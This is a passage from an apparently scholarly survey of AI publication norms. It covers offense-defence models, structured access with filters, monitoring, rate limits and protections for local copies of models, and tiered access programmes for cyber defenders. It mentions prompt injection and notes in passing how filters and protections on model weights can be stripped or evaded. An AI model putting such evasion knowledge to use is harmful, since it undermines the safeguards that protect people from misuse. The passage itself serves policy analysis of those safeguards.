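If p is 0.1 for that flaw, harm rises from 10 to 18, even with a patch that removes 80% of it. If the maker has instead sent out the patch before the announcement, so that d is 0.95, harm falls from 10 to 4.5. The case for disclosing software flaws may therefore depend less on what attackers already know than on getting the patch to users first. That makes the case harder to extend to AI methods for which no patch exists.

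The formula also treats all attackers as equally harmful and leaves out the weeks or years between an attack becoming possible and a defence becoming common. If criminals adopt voice imitation in a month and banks respond in three years, a d measured at the end of the third year does not reflect most of the damage.

### When someone else would publish anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers who are estimating what attackers would have even without their paper to ignore the chance that someone else will publish the same finding. The rule makes sense when several laboratories are close to the same result, even though a fraudster could use any of their papers. Each laboratory can truthfully say that its own silence would achieve little, but if they all publish for that reason, the method becomes public when together they could have withheld it.

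In the voice example, publication raises harm from 30 to 72, an increase of 42. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will publish the same method at about the same time, with the same effects on attackers and defenders. If the laboratory does not publish, the expected harm is 67.8 (nine-tenths of 72 plus one-tenth of 30). Publishing raises that to 72, so the laboratory's own decision adds only 4.2.

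A conference or a group of laboratories setting a common norm should use the larger figure, because its decision can cover rivals too. For a laboratory acting alone, the smaller figure is a better estimate of its paper's effect. Under the rule, that laboratory would give up credit and scientific benefit even though others may not show the same restraint. OpenAI faced this problem in 2019, when other groups released models similar to the one it was withholding.

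Kapoor and colleagues cite Shevlane and Dafoe's paper to show that the balance between attackers and defenders can be unstable, but their own framework treats rivals differently. Its baseline for marginal risk can be hypothetical, such as a world where a competitor releases something similar. Someone using that baseline could approve a release that Shevlane and Dafoe's rule would count as harmful, even if everyone agreed on how attackers and defenders would behave. The rule is a proposal about responsibility, so better forecasts of misuse would not settle whether to accept it.

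### How far one verdict can reach

"AI research" includes voice imitation, tumour detection and proofs about how fast an algorithm learns. A single judgment about the whole field would be too coarse to guide anyone, but judging each paper separately would take a lot of work and require forecasts that few authors can make. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the right level of generality in another appendix, and their phrase about a fraction of cases allows for large differences between subfields.

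Attackers searching software for flaws start with an advantage because they need only one that works, while defenders must deal with all of them. But defenders have better access to their own systems. They can scan for flaws before attackers do, watch running programs for signs of a break-in and pay outsiders to report what they find. Kapoor and colleagues expected language models to strengthen this work, provided that defenders keep their better access and invest in the tools.

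Victims of fake sexual images have no comparable advantage. Even before the current image generators existed, one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women. The newer programs can run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues think stopping their spread is generally impossible. They see more hope in acting against versions tuned for this purpose and in having websites take down the images. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions have opposite answers for the two misuses, as a good framework should allow. An author who knows only that a paper is about AI therefore knows almost nothing about its security value.

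In biology, a better model may not make up for a weak defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a defender who has a very capable program for predicting protein structures, but who might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone else developed with a weaker program. If so, large firms and governments could stay ahead of attackers in AI and still be unable to protect people from them.

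Later writers have sometimes stated the 2020 conclusion more strongly than Shevlane and Dafoe did. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists their factors and applies them to open-weight models. It attributes to them the tentative view that open release will probably tilt the balance towards offence as AI models become more capable and complex. Their original claim was about some fraction of AI research, much of which involves no release of weights. The 2023 paper then makes the weaker claim that open-sourcing AI leans towards offence more than open-sourcing software does. That could be true even if most open models helped defenders more than attackers.

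The paper adds technical reasons why AI is hard to fix. Developers poorly understand how advanced models work internally, so they may be unable to find the source of a failure. A model also has trouble telling an ordinary input from a prompt injection, which is an instruction an attacker hides in the text the model reads. And developers cannot ensure that everyone who downloaded a flawed model will install a corrected one. These are good reasons to expect lasting faults in models, but Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with preventing harm from models that work as intended, such as the voice imitator used to take the grandmother's money.

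### When both sides grow stronger

A published tool can make both attackers and defenders more capable, and the two effects may not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how the balance changes as both sides invest more. They use what economists call a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for any combination of the two sides' investments.

In their simplest cyber model, a system contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker searches hard enough to find A of them and the defender hard enough to find D, each at random. A flaw that both find is useless to the attacker, because the defender patches it. The attacker is left with the flaws the defender missed, and as long as neither side has found everything, their expected number is

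A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose there are ten flaws and the two sides always search equally hard. The attacker's expected number of usable flaws first rises and then falls:

| Flaws each side finds | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws only the attacker has | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders find mostly different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Later, the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and it also appears in their model of a land invasion. Small armies leave gaps in a border where an attacker can concentrate forces and break through, but a defender with enough soldiers can hold the whole line. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have fared better against Germany in 1940 if both countries had spent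 twice as much, because cost was one reason the French left their fortifications along the Belgian frontier unfinished.

The same mechanism applies to automatic tools for finding software flaws. If a laboratory publishes such a tool, both sides move to the right in the table, and the effect depends on where they started. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected better tools to help attackers first and defenders later, other things being equal. But they thought defenders might gain sooner because two copies of a program may find the same flaws, which the defender then patches, whereas two people searching by hand tend to notice different ones. Their simplest model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. In practice, programmers keep adding code, so defenders reach the favourable end of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

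Some conflicts never reach a stage that favours defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires missiles to intercept incoming ones. If it fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred. The ship could prevent this increase only by firing enough interceptors to form a virtual wall, and they would probably get in each other's way. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible but far from certain that swarms of drones would eventually favour defenders.

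Garfinkel and Dafoe's reassuring result depends on several conditions, two of which are especially relevant to publication. A fully protected target must be nearly safe, and with enough investment the defender must be able to protect every target. A patched program meets the first condition, at least for that flaw. Voice fraud may meet neither, because a person who has been warned about it may still believe the next call, and no bank can guard every customer's telephone. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result does not yet extend to the kinds of misuse that worried Shevlane and Dafoe most.

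The result also assumes that defenders spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) accepts this assumption for leading technology companies, some of which have begun to invest in AI-driven defences. But if an organisation invests nothing, attackers who spend anything have the advantage. For example, a hospital running old software gains nothing from a published tool for finding flaws if nobody there uses it, while criminals can use the tool to find flaws in the hospital's computers.

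*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model with nearly the opposite pattern. In it, an attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and weakens the defender's AI. The weakening effect is zero when the defender has no AI and grows with each unit the defender adds. The defender may at first get more from each unit of investment than the attacker does, but lose that advantage as its own investment grows. Whether more AI eventually favours defenders therefore depends partly on whether attackers can turn defensive systems into targets. A detector that they can study and learn to fool is a much better target than a patch.

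### The problem of measurement

Shevlane and Dafoe provide no way to measure their factors or combine them into a score. Two careful people can accept the framework and still disagree about a particular paper because they have different estimates of how many criminals could rebuild the method. The break-even formula shows which numbers matter, but nobody has reliable values for them.

Earlier military scholars also disagreed about how to measure the offense-defense balance. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They thought critics had exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure, though they expected their own approach to draw new criticism. Territory is at least something definite to win or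 lose. For cyberattacks, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to spending, damage, difficulty or the temptation to attack. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is "probably not so useful", since the aim is to push it towards defence either way.

That advice is sensible for someone choosing which defences to build, but less helpful to an author deciding whether to publish a finished paper. That decision should depend on whether publication would shift the balance towards attackers, which is a question even for work on defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI capabilities developed for protection may also speed up attacks, and lists how to steer the balance towards safety among the open problems. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classifies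 the relevant factors and leaves it to future research to quantify them.

It can be hard to predict how a technology will affect the balance between offence and defence. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), an essay for a general audience, Garfinkel and Dafoe note that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had already strengthened defence. They think the effects of expanding an existing capability are easier to forecast than those of introducing a new one, because attackers and defenders work out new tactics by trial and error. A paper that makes a known kind of fraud cheaper to commit should therefore be easier to judge than one that makes a new kind possible, though the latter paper may be more dangerous.

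### A defence of the analogy with software

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that people who work on AI can learn much from computer security's long experience with openness. They start from the principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883 for military codes, that a secure system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They grant that secrecy can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it because it leaves flaws in place and keeps other designers from learning from them.

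One example from Hall and colleagues also tests the claim that social systems are hard to patch. Companies and public bodies used to publish personal records after removing the names, believing that this protected the people in them. In a series of studies around the 2000s, researchers identified people in data from the internet company AOL, the film service Netflix and population registers. Others had voiced doubts before, but Hall and colleagues credit the working attacks with making organisations take the risk seriously. Publication changed how institutions behaved without any software update, and they now seem less willing to release such data.

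This case is encouraging but unusually easy, because a limited number of organisations had to stop doing something and each could decide on its own. Stopping voice fraud would require millions of people to adopt a new habit and keep it up. Even the easier change took years, and nobody could withdraw the records that were already public.

Hall and colleagues claim only a limited parallel on deliberate misuse. Security researchers have overwhelmingly supported encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, although criminals use both. The functions that shelter criminals also protect journalists and dissidents. Shevlane and Dafoe's balance gives little weight to this kind of benefit because it compares misuse of a technology with protection against that misuse, and a journalist hiding from a hostile government is protected from something else. Anyone applying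 the framework to such a tool would have to add that benefit separately to avoid understating how much the tool improves people's safety.

Hall and colleagues also recognise that the analogy between AI and computer security is strained in places. It is usually fairly clear whom a software flaw affects. But if a researcher finds that a model can reveal private text from its training data, she might owe a warning to the developer, the owner of the data or the people the text describes, and their interests may conflict. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that biosecurity might be a better comparison for AI, mainly because weaknesses in AI and in biosecurity are both hard to fix. Under that comparison, governments would have more responsibility for AI than they are now understood to have.

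## Structured access: using a model without holding it

Some biological laboratories print DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the molecule, but the laboratory keeps the printer and screens each order in case someone is trying to make a weapon. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that AI developers could offer their models in a similar way. People would use a model without receiving what they would need to copy it or remove its limits.

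Structured access would give a laboratory with a voice-imitation model an alternative to publishing or withholding it. Shevlane wanted the debate about publication norms to focus on how developers arrange access to a model, though he still thought it important to ask which information they should share.

### Information and tools

A file of model weights is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. When run on a suitable computer, it is also a tool that can write the conclusion of an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Shevlane proposed letting people use the tool without giving them the information. He compared this to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

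Discussions of publication norms had mostly assumed that developers would use selective disclosure, publishing some parts of a project and holding back others. This works well for facts, so a government can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has without revealing where they are. But it works badly for technical know-how, because the same knowledge serves both good and bad purposes. Shevlane sees no "sweet spot" where a user knows enough for the beneficial uses and too little for the harmful ones.

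His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive or biased, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People who could not replace the missing code were unable to use the chatbot, but leaving it out did not change what the chatbot would write, so anyone who found substitute code online still got the offensive replies.

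Shevlane acknowledges that people who take the trouble to find the missing code may be more responsible on average. But having to find the code is a poor test of character because passing it depends on programming skill, which a spammer may have and a schoolteacher may lack.

Selective disclosure has two further drawbacks. A developer who learns a year later that people are misusing the model cannot take the information back. Recipients can also pass it on, so a laboratory that sends weights to twenty trusted universities depends on the discretion of everyone there who can open the file.

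Shevlane also classes OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure. Releasing smaller models first was a crude way to limit harmful uses, because they were worse at most things, not only at writing convincing fake news. OpenAI decided when people received each model, but once they had downloaded it, OpenAI couldn't stop them from fine-tuning it or control how they used it.

### Two kinds of control

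Structured access combines two kinds of control. The first kind, use controls, governs who may use a system, for what purpose and with which capabilities. Developers can build these controls into the software, for example by training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, or by adding a second model that blocks certain outputs. Developers can also build them into the procedures for getting access. Shevlane imagines a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose illnesses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or could leave the model alone and turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. The second method is more precise, since a hospital could still use the model to translate its leaflets.

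Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the system, or building their own version of it, to escape the use controls. At a minimum, the developer keeps the weights and training code private and protects its servers from thieves.

A laboratory needs both to restrict how people use a model and to stop them from altering or rebuilding it. Suppose a voice-imitation program copies a voice only if the speaker has read out a sentence of consent. If the laboratory publishes the weights and code, a fraudster can delete that check. Vetting customers would also fail if outsiders could rebuild the model and give it to people the laboratory had rejected. But preventing alteration and rebuilding is not enough if the program never asks for consent. The fraudster could then upload a recording of a victim's grandson and copy his voice without changing the program.

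Developers must keep some things secret to prevent others from reproducing a model. Shevlane thinks they rarely need to keep everything secret, because some facts about a model are valuable to the public but would barely help anyone rebuild it. He also concedes that letting people use a model reveals information. At the very least, competitors learn that the capability is possible. Solaiman reports that testing software from EleutherAI could determine the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

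The chapter covers trained models. A researcher who has only a paper describing a new method has no model to host, and must still decide whether publishing the paper would help attackers more than defenders.

### Local copies

A developer can try to apply both kinds of control to software that runs on the user's own computer. Some people have similarly called for manufacturers to build locks into DNA printers that limit what the owner can print. Shevlane lists three ways to protect a local copy of a neural network.

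| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Obfuscation by distillation | The developer trains a smaller, simpler model on the outputs of the original and gives users only the smaller one. This hides the original's structure, and the smaller model is harder to fine-tune. |
| Added sensitivity | The developer adds weights that leave the model's performance unchanged but badly disrupt it if anyone alters them, as fine-tuning would. |
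| Encryption | The developer trains the model to work well only with a secret key, which it can store on trusted hardware. The encrypted weights also resist fine-tuning. |

Ordinary anti-piracy methods can help too. A developer might require a licence key that expires, make the program's code hard to read, or seal the program inside hardware that the owner can't easily open.

Shevlane judged controlling how people use local copies of a model "an uphill struggle". The developer cannot see what people do with a local copy, so it cannot enforce rules about permitted uses. A safety filter that is a separate program from the model may be easy to remove. Skilled attackers might also recover a model from its converted form as their tools improve. Solaiman cites research that found many methods for protecting a model's weights do not withstand attack.

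Swire's point about repeated attempts explains much of the weakness. Attackers can test a local copy as often as they like without alerting the developer, but their attempts on a hosted model leave a record on the developer's computers.

Some products still need a local copy of the model. A self-driving car, for example, has to keep working when it loses its internet connection. Shevlane saw such cases as the main reason to keep improving protections for local copies. For most other purposes, he preferred to keep the model in the cloud, on computers that users reach over the internet.

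### One request through a hosted model

Suppose the laboratory keeps its voice model on its own servers. A speech therapist wants to make a synthetic voice for a patient who will soon lose his own.

She logs in, which identifies her clinic to the laboratory. Her account belongs to a tier for clinics that the laboratory has checked. Clinics in this tier may create a voice from a recording, while ordinary customers can use only voices that paid actors have supplied. The clinic has agreed to terms that allow medical use and forbid telephone sales. When she uploads the recording, a filter compares it with the patient's spoken consent and would stop the request if the two voices differed. The model then creates the new voice. The laboratory records the request, and a monitoring program searches the records for unusual activity. The clinic may create five voices a month, and this is its second.

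Three months later, a thief steals the therapist's password and tries to copy sixty voices in one night. The consent filter should reject them. If he has found a way around it, the limit stops him after five, and the monitoring program alerts the laboratory, which closes the account. The thief keeps any speech he has saved but can't make more, and the laboratory can repair the filter for all its customers the same day.

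Real services had used several of these controls by 2022. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API for both commercial and safety reasons, and divided the model's uses into three groups. It treated some as generally safe, such as picking out keywords in a passage. It banned others, including spam, and decided case by case on sensitive ones such as writing social media posts. Google's image-recognition service could identify only the faces of celebrities on a set list, and Google restricted who could use the feature.

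Companies that build products on a hosted model can add their own restrictions. Shevlane describes a chatbot meant only for mathematics. The chatbot's program inserts sample questions and answers before the customer's question, then sends all of it to GPT-3. The samples include a question about the 1996 American presidential election, which the chatbot politely declines to answer. GPT-3 tends to continue the pattern, so it should decline other questions unrelated to mathematics. OpenAI could read what the program sent and notice if the company later dropped the restriction.

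Limits on the number of requests slow down mass misuse. If each account may generate 200 messages a day, a spammer who wants to send a million a day needs 5,000 accounts. The limits also make it harder to steal the model by distillation, which requires many of its outputs. But the laboratory can't set the limit very low without also getting in the way of honest customers and of researchers who need to run thousands of tests.

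The power to withdraw access matters most when nobody can predict how people will use a model. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his summary of the chapter for a general audience, Shevlane relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become clear only after they are irreversible. A developer that hosts its model can restrict what the model does, or shut it down, once the harm appears. This is an advantage over publishing the weights, but only if the developer notices the harm and is willing to give up the income.

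### Structured access on the gradient of release

Solaiman places structured access at the API level of her scale of release. Outsiders can do more research through an API than through a web page, and the developer can still track them.

The placement is reasonable but can mislead, because the scale mainly measures how much of a system outsiders receive. Two models on the same level may have very different controls. One developer might sell API access to anyone with a credit card and never look at the records, while another vets every customer. Only the second fully practises structured access. Solaiman treats vetting as a separate choice, which a developer can make for hosted, API or downloadable models, though she considers it unreliable for downloads because researchers pass files to colleagues. A model can also move along the scale quickly. In her example, Stability AI first offered its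 image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers in 2022, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

Developers have since added more intermediate levels of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fine-tuning through an API as a separate level, with GPT-5 as the example.

A model's level on the scale is also a poor indicator of who can use it in practice. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, the largest version of an open-weight model from Meta, would take at least eight specialised chips even in compressed form. At about $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $200,000, before the cost of the servers. Many people instead rent the hardware or pay another company to run the model. Still, a small clinic might find it easier to get access to a hosted closed model than to an open one it would have to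 run itself. Easy interfaces also help unskilled wrongdoers, so a developer that hosts a model with weak use controls may let more people misuse it.

### What Shevlane left unfinished

Shevlane regarded structured access as immature. He wanted people to be able to modify hosted models and study how they work inside, as they can with open models.

He proposed that users should be able to fine-tune a hosted model under supervision. A user would send in training examples, and the developer would check them for safety before changing the model on its own computers. A law firm could then adapt a model to its contracts without holding the weights. This part of the proposal has made the most progress. OpenAI was still planning such a service for GPT-3 when he wrote the chapter and was running it by the time of the summary.

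Remote interpretability research has advanced much less. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. For example, a researcher might want to see which artificial neurons become active when a model writes something false, then switch them off to see whether the model stops doing so. Shevlane suggested that the researcher could send the developer a program for the analysis, and the developer would run it and return only the results. He compared this to a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. Alternatively, the developer could give approved researchers logins with deeper access if they agreed to keep certain details confidential. In the summary he added that developers could share copies of a model saved at earlier stages of training, so that outsiders could study how its abilities developed.

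Deciding how much of a model to expose is difficult because results that help a researcher understand it might also help a thief rebuild it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the effect of different forms of access on model theft as an unanswered question. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a project at the British security institute RUSI, has since brought together AI laboratories, evaluators and security specialists to examine the risks.

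In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access to models researchers need. Most tests of what a model can do required only sending it many inputs and reading the outputs, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research often required inspecting and changing the model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get enough access to the most capable models.

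Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a separate "research API". It would give trusted researchers more information about each model, keep old versions available and allow fine-tuning. Researchers could also compare related models of different sizes and see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. Their list of core features did not include access to a model's internals, so an API with every feature on the list would still be insufficient for much interpretability research.

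Hosted access to word probabilities has become more limited. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model that gave outsiders its internal states. The last ones they knew of that let users look up the probability of any word they chose were two early models, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. Even simple experiments can depend on these probabilities. To find out whether a model has learned some grammar, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and to the same sentence with one error. Asking the model which sentence is correct would also test how well it answers questions.

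The technology for remote study already exists. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, which run large models on shared computers and let researchers examine the models' internal states over the internet. These models are open-weight, so their developers had already made public what remote access could protect. Companies with closed models have yet to offer this kind of access.

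The control that lets a company cut off fraudsters from a hosted model also lets it change or withdraw a model that researchers are studying, a problem for science that Shevlane did not discuss. One study found that the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Michaelov and colleagues report that OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions in that study, so nobody can repeat the work on them. They conclude that researchers should use open-weight models where they can, with exceptions for some kinds of research, such as showing that an AI system can do a certain task at all or studying how people respond to the products they use every day.

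Special logins for researchers have developed unevenly too. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that offered academics access to advanced AI or computing power in September 2026. Of the six run by AI companies, three gave out credits to spend on a model, two gave user accounts, and one offered a mixture. Free credits may let a researcher do a great deal, but they mainly solve a shortage of money, whereas Shevlane wanted researchers to see more of the model than paying customers could.

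Shevlane's last proposal was a shared host he called "GitHub for structured access". It would hold models from many developers, but users would run them there instead of downloading them. Expert staff would decide which capabilities each kind of user could have, applying the same standards to every model. A university group that built a risky model would no longer have to choose between publishing it and paying for its own servers, filters and monitoring. The group would also no longer make every decision about access alone, which was part of his answer to the charge that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. The existing research services have similar hardware, but they host models that anyone can download, so they have little reason to restrict who uses which capability.

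### Cost and enforcement

In an online discussion of *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, one reader asked how much structured access would cost a laboratory compared with simply putting the model online. The reader also doubted that developers could enforce their rules, since checking every request would take a lot of work and people who break rules try to hide it. The reader suggested building a common open-source system so that each laboratory would not have to build its own.

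Shevlane, who apparently wrote the reply, welcomed the common system. He mentioned OpenMined, a group that develops tools for studying private data and models, but called the area neglected. Another commenter thought laboratories might not want to share their research tools, which are hard to build and take further work to prepare for public use.

Shared software would reduce the cost of setting up a service more than the cost of running it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that such arrangements need continuing investment and monitoring. A laboratory that publishes its model's weights can leave those expenses to whoever downloads them, so a developer that earns nothing from a model has a financial reason to publish the weights. A company that charges for each request can recover the cost from its customers.

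Structured access can also burden users. Lavinda, a chemist at an American university, won 25 accounts for her research group and asked the university's technology department whether she could use them. The department sent an automatic receipt but had given no substantive answer 18 days later. This is a single case, and the university required approval even for free AI products, so she might have waited just as long to use a downloaded model.

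According to the reply to the *Sharing Powerful AI Models* discussion, software could do much of the monitoring needed for enforcement, especially as AI improved. In a hypothetical service that handles a million requests a day, if a person can check one a minute for eight hours, reading them all would take more than 2,000 people. If a program picks out the most suspicious one in a thousand, two people can read nearly all of those, but they will miss any misuse the program doesn't flag.

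The reply also conceded that a user's requests and the model's answers do not always contain enough information to reveal misuse. Suppose a customer asks for twenty short, cheerful reviews of a kettle, each in a different style. A shop owner might want them as samples for testing a new website, and a fraudster might post them under twenty false names. The text could be identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only the text could not tell the two customers apart. The developer can ask customers who they are and what they intend to do, and can close an account if a website later traces false reviews to it. But a fraudster can lie, and the website may never discover that the reviews are false.

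## Restricting first to give defenders time

A developer that hosts its model can close the account of someone who misuses it, but it can't stop someone else from training a similar model and publishing the weights. Some writers on AI policy therefore treat restrictions on a capability as temporary. In their view, a restriction is useful because it delays the capability's spread, and its value depends largely on what defenders do in that time.

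### Why restrictions run out

Capabilities spread mainly because training gets cheaper. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computation than GPT-3. A rule to keep a fixed level of capability from spreading would have to cover more and smaller developers each year, and perhaps eventually private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider this both impractical and undesirable.

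*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 piece by the policy researcher Helen Toner, explains how this can happen even though the best models keep getting more expensive. Training the most advanced model takes an enormous computing cluster, which a government can find and watch. But the cost of reproducing any particular ability drops quickly once someone has achieved it. A task that needed such a cluster may run on a high-end laptop a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in a large plot of land are enough. Inspectors would have to watch more people each year and would still miss a growing number of bombs.

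Toner was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed to keep models that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, guard model weights and build safeguards into the models. She accepts that each measure may be useful for a while, but thinks a permanent regime would be ineffective and damage people's freedom. She also disagrees with supporters of open models who show that permanent restriction would fail but don't address what to do then. If the restriction fails, attackers will have the capability, and someone still has to prepare for that.

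*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers publish a model's weights only once they have evidence that it is safe enough, rather than on a set date. It accepts that some future models may never qualify. It also describes how one company's caution can fail to restrain another. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the ability to help make such weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Still, restrictions on a dangerous model stop working once any other developer publishes the weights of an equally dangerous one.

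### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly forecast a capability and ends when anyone can obtain it. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Developers can give defenders more time by delaying wide release, and researchers can do so by forecasting the danger earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Suppose tests reveal a capability six months before a laboratory finishes the model, and open models match it eighteen months after the model is finished. Defenders then have two years to prepare. A forecast three months earlier would give them as much extra time as a three-month delay in open release, without making honest users wait longer for the model.

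In the invented example of voice imitation, harm rose from 30 to 72 units once the method spread. If these are yearly totals, delaying the spread by a year prevents 42 units of harm even if nobody prepares. If banks and telephone companies use that year to raise the share of harm they prevent from 20% to 60%, harm after the spread will be 36 units a year instead of 72. Toner assumes the capability will spread anyway, so a restriction can change only when it spreads and how well prepared people are.

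Preparation need not involve AI. Toner's examples include teaching the operators of power and water systems about new kinds of attack, planning how the economy would recover from an attack, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She offers them as sketches, since she is not an expert in computer security or biosecurity.

Bernardi and colleagues give a more systematic account of what they call societal adaptation. They trace harm through a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions target the first two steps, while adaptation targets the later ones on the assumption that the capability will spread. For example, governments could make AI-enabled terrorist attacks on a power grid less likely by cooperating to detect and prosecute the attackers, and utilities could use their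 own AI systems to find and repair flaws. If an attack succeeded anyway, hospitals with backup power could keep working while engineers followed a rehearsed plan to restart the grid.

Measures that limit the damage are especially useful where nobody can patch the weakness. They also leave the technology available. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, by contrast, might hinder a terrorist but would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease.

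Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society more time to adapt, but they do not expect time alone to be enough. People took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may move much faster than tobacco did. Institutions also need the money, skill and authority to carry out the defences that researchers identify.

### Giving defenders the model first

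If a laboratory keeps a model to itself, defenders have to prepare without it. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, proposed giving defenders a head start through differential access. It defines this as shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* recommends stricter access as capabilities become more dangerous. Developers should promote low-risk tools widely, including through open access. They should control the distribution of medium-risk tools and give certain defenders priority. The riskiest capabilities should be withheld from all but a few selected defenders. Access also depends on how important a defender is and how securely it can use the model. In one of the report's example schemes, a government or company keeps a very capable system under tight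 control and uses it to test other organisations' defences for them. A hospital could then learn where it was vulnerable without running or protecting the model itself.

A developer can satisfy Shevlane's definition of structured access by turning away most applicants, whereas IAPS also expects developers to get the model to people who will use it for defence.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

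OpenAI started its programme on 5 February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) said the model could greatly speed up finding and fixing software flaws but also brought new risks. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated check would meet fewer obstacles when they asked for help with security work. A limited set of organisations received more permissive models.

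In April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. Those in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and wanted its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". An organisation that applies must identify itself and a contact person, explain how it plans to use the access, and be willing to answer further questions after it is admitted.

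In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published flaw in the web software React. A defender might want the exploit to check that a repair works. The default public model either flags the request as a possible security risk or declines to write the exploit and offers a safer test. The warning also includes instructions for applying for trusted access.

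OpenAI later extended the tiered approach to a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026.

### Anthropic's Mythos programme

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public and gave access only to selected organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped eventually to offer models of similar ability with safeguards that would block their most dangerous outputs.

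In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. It held back from general release because it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and, to its knowledge, neither had any other developer.

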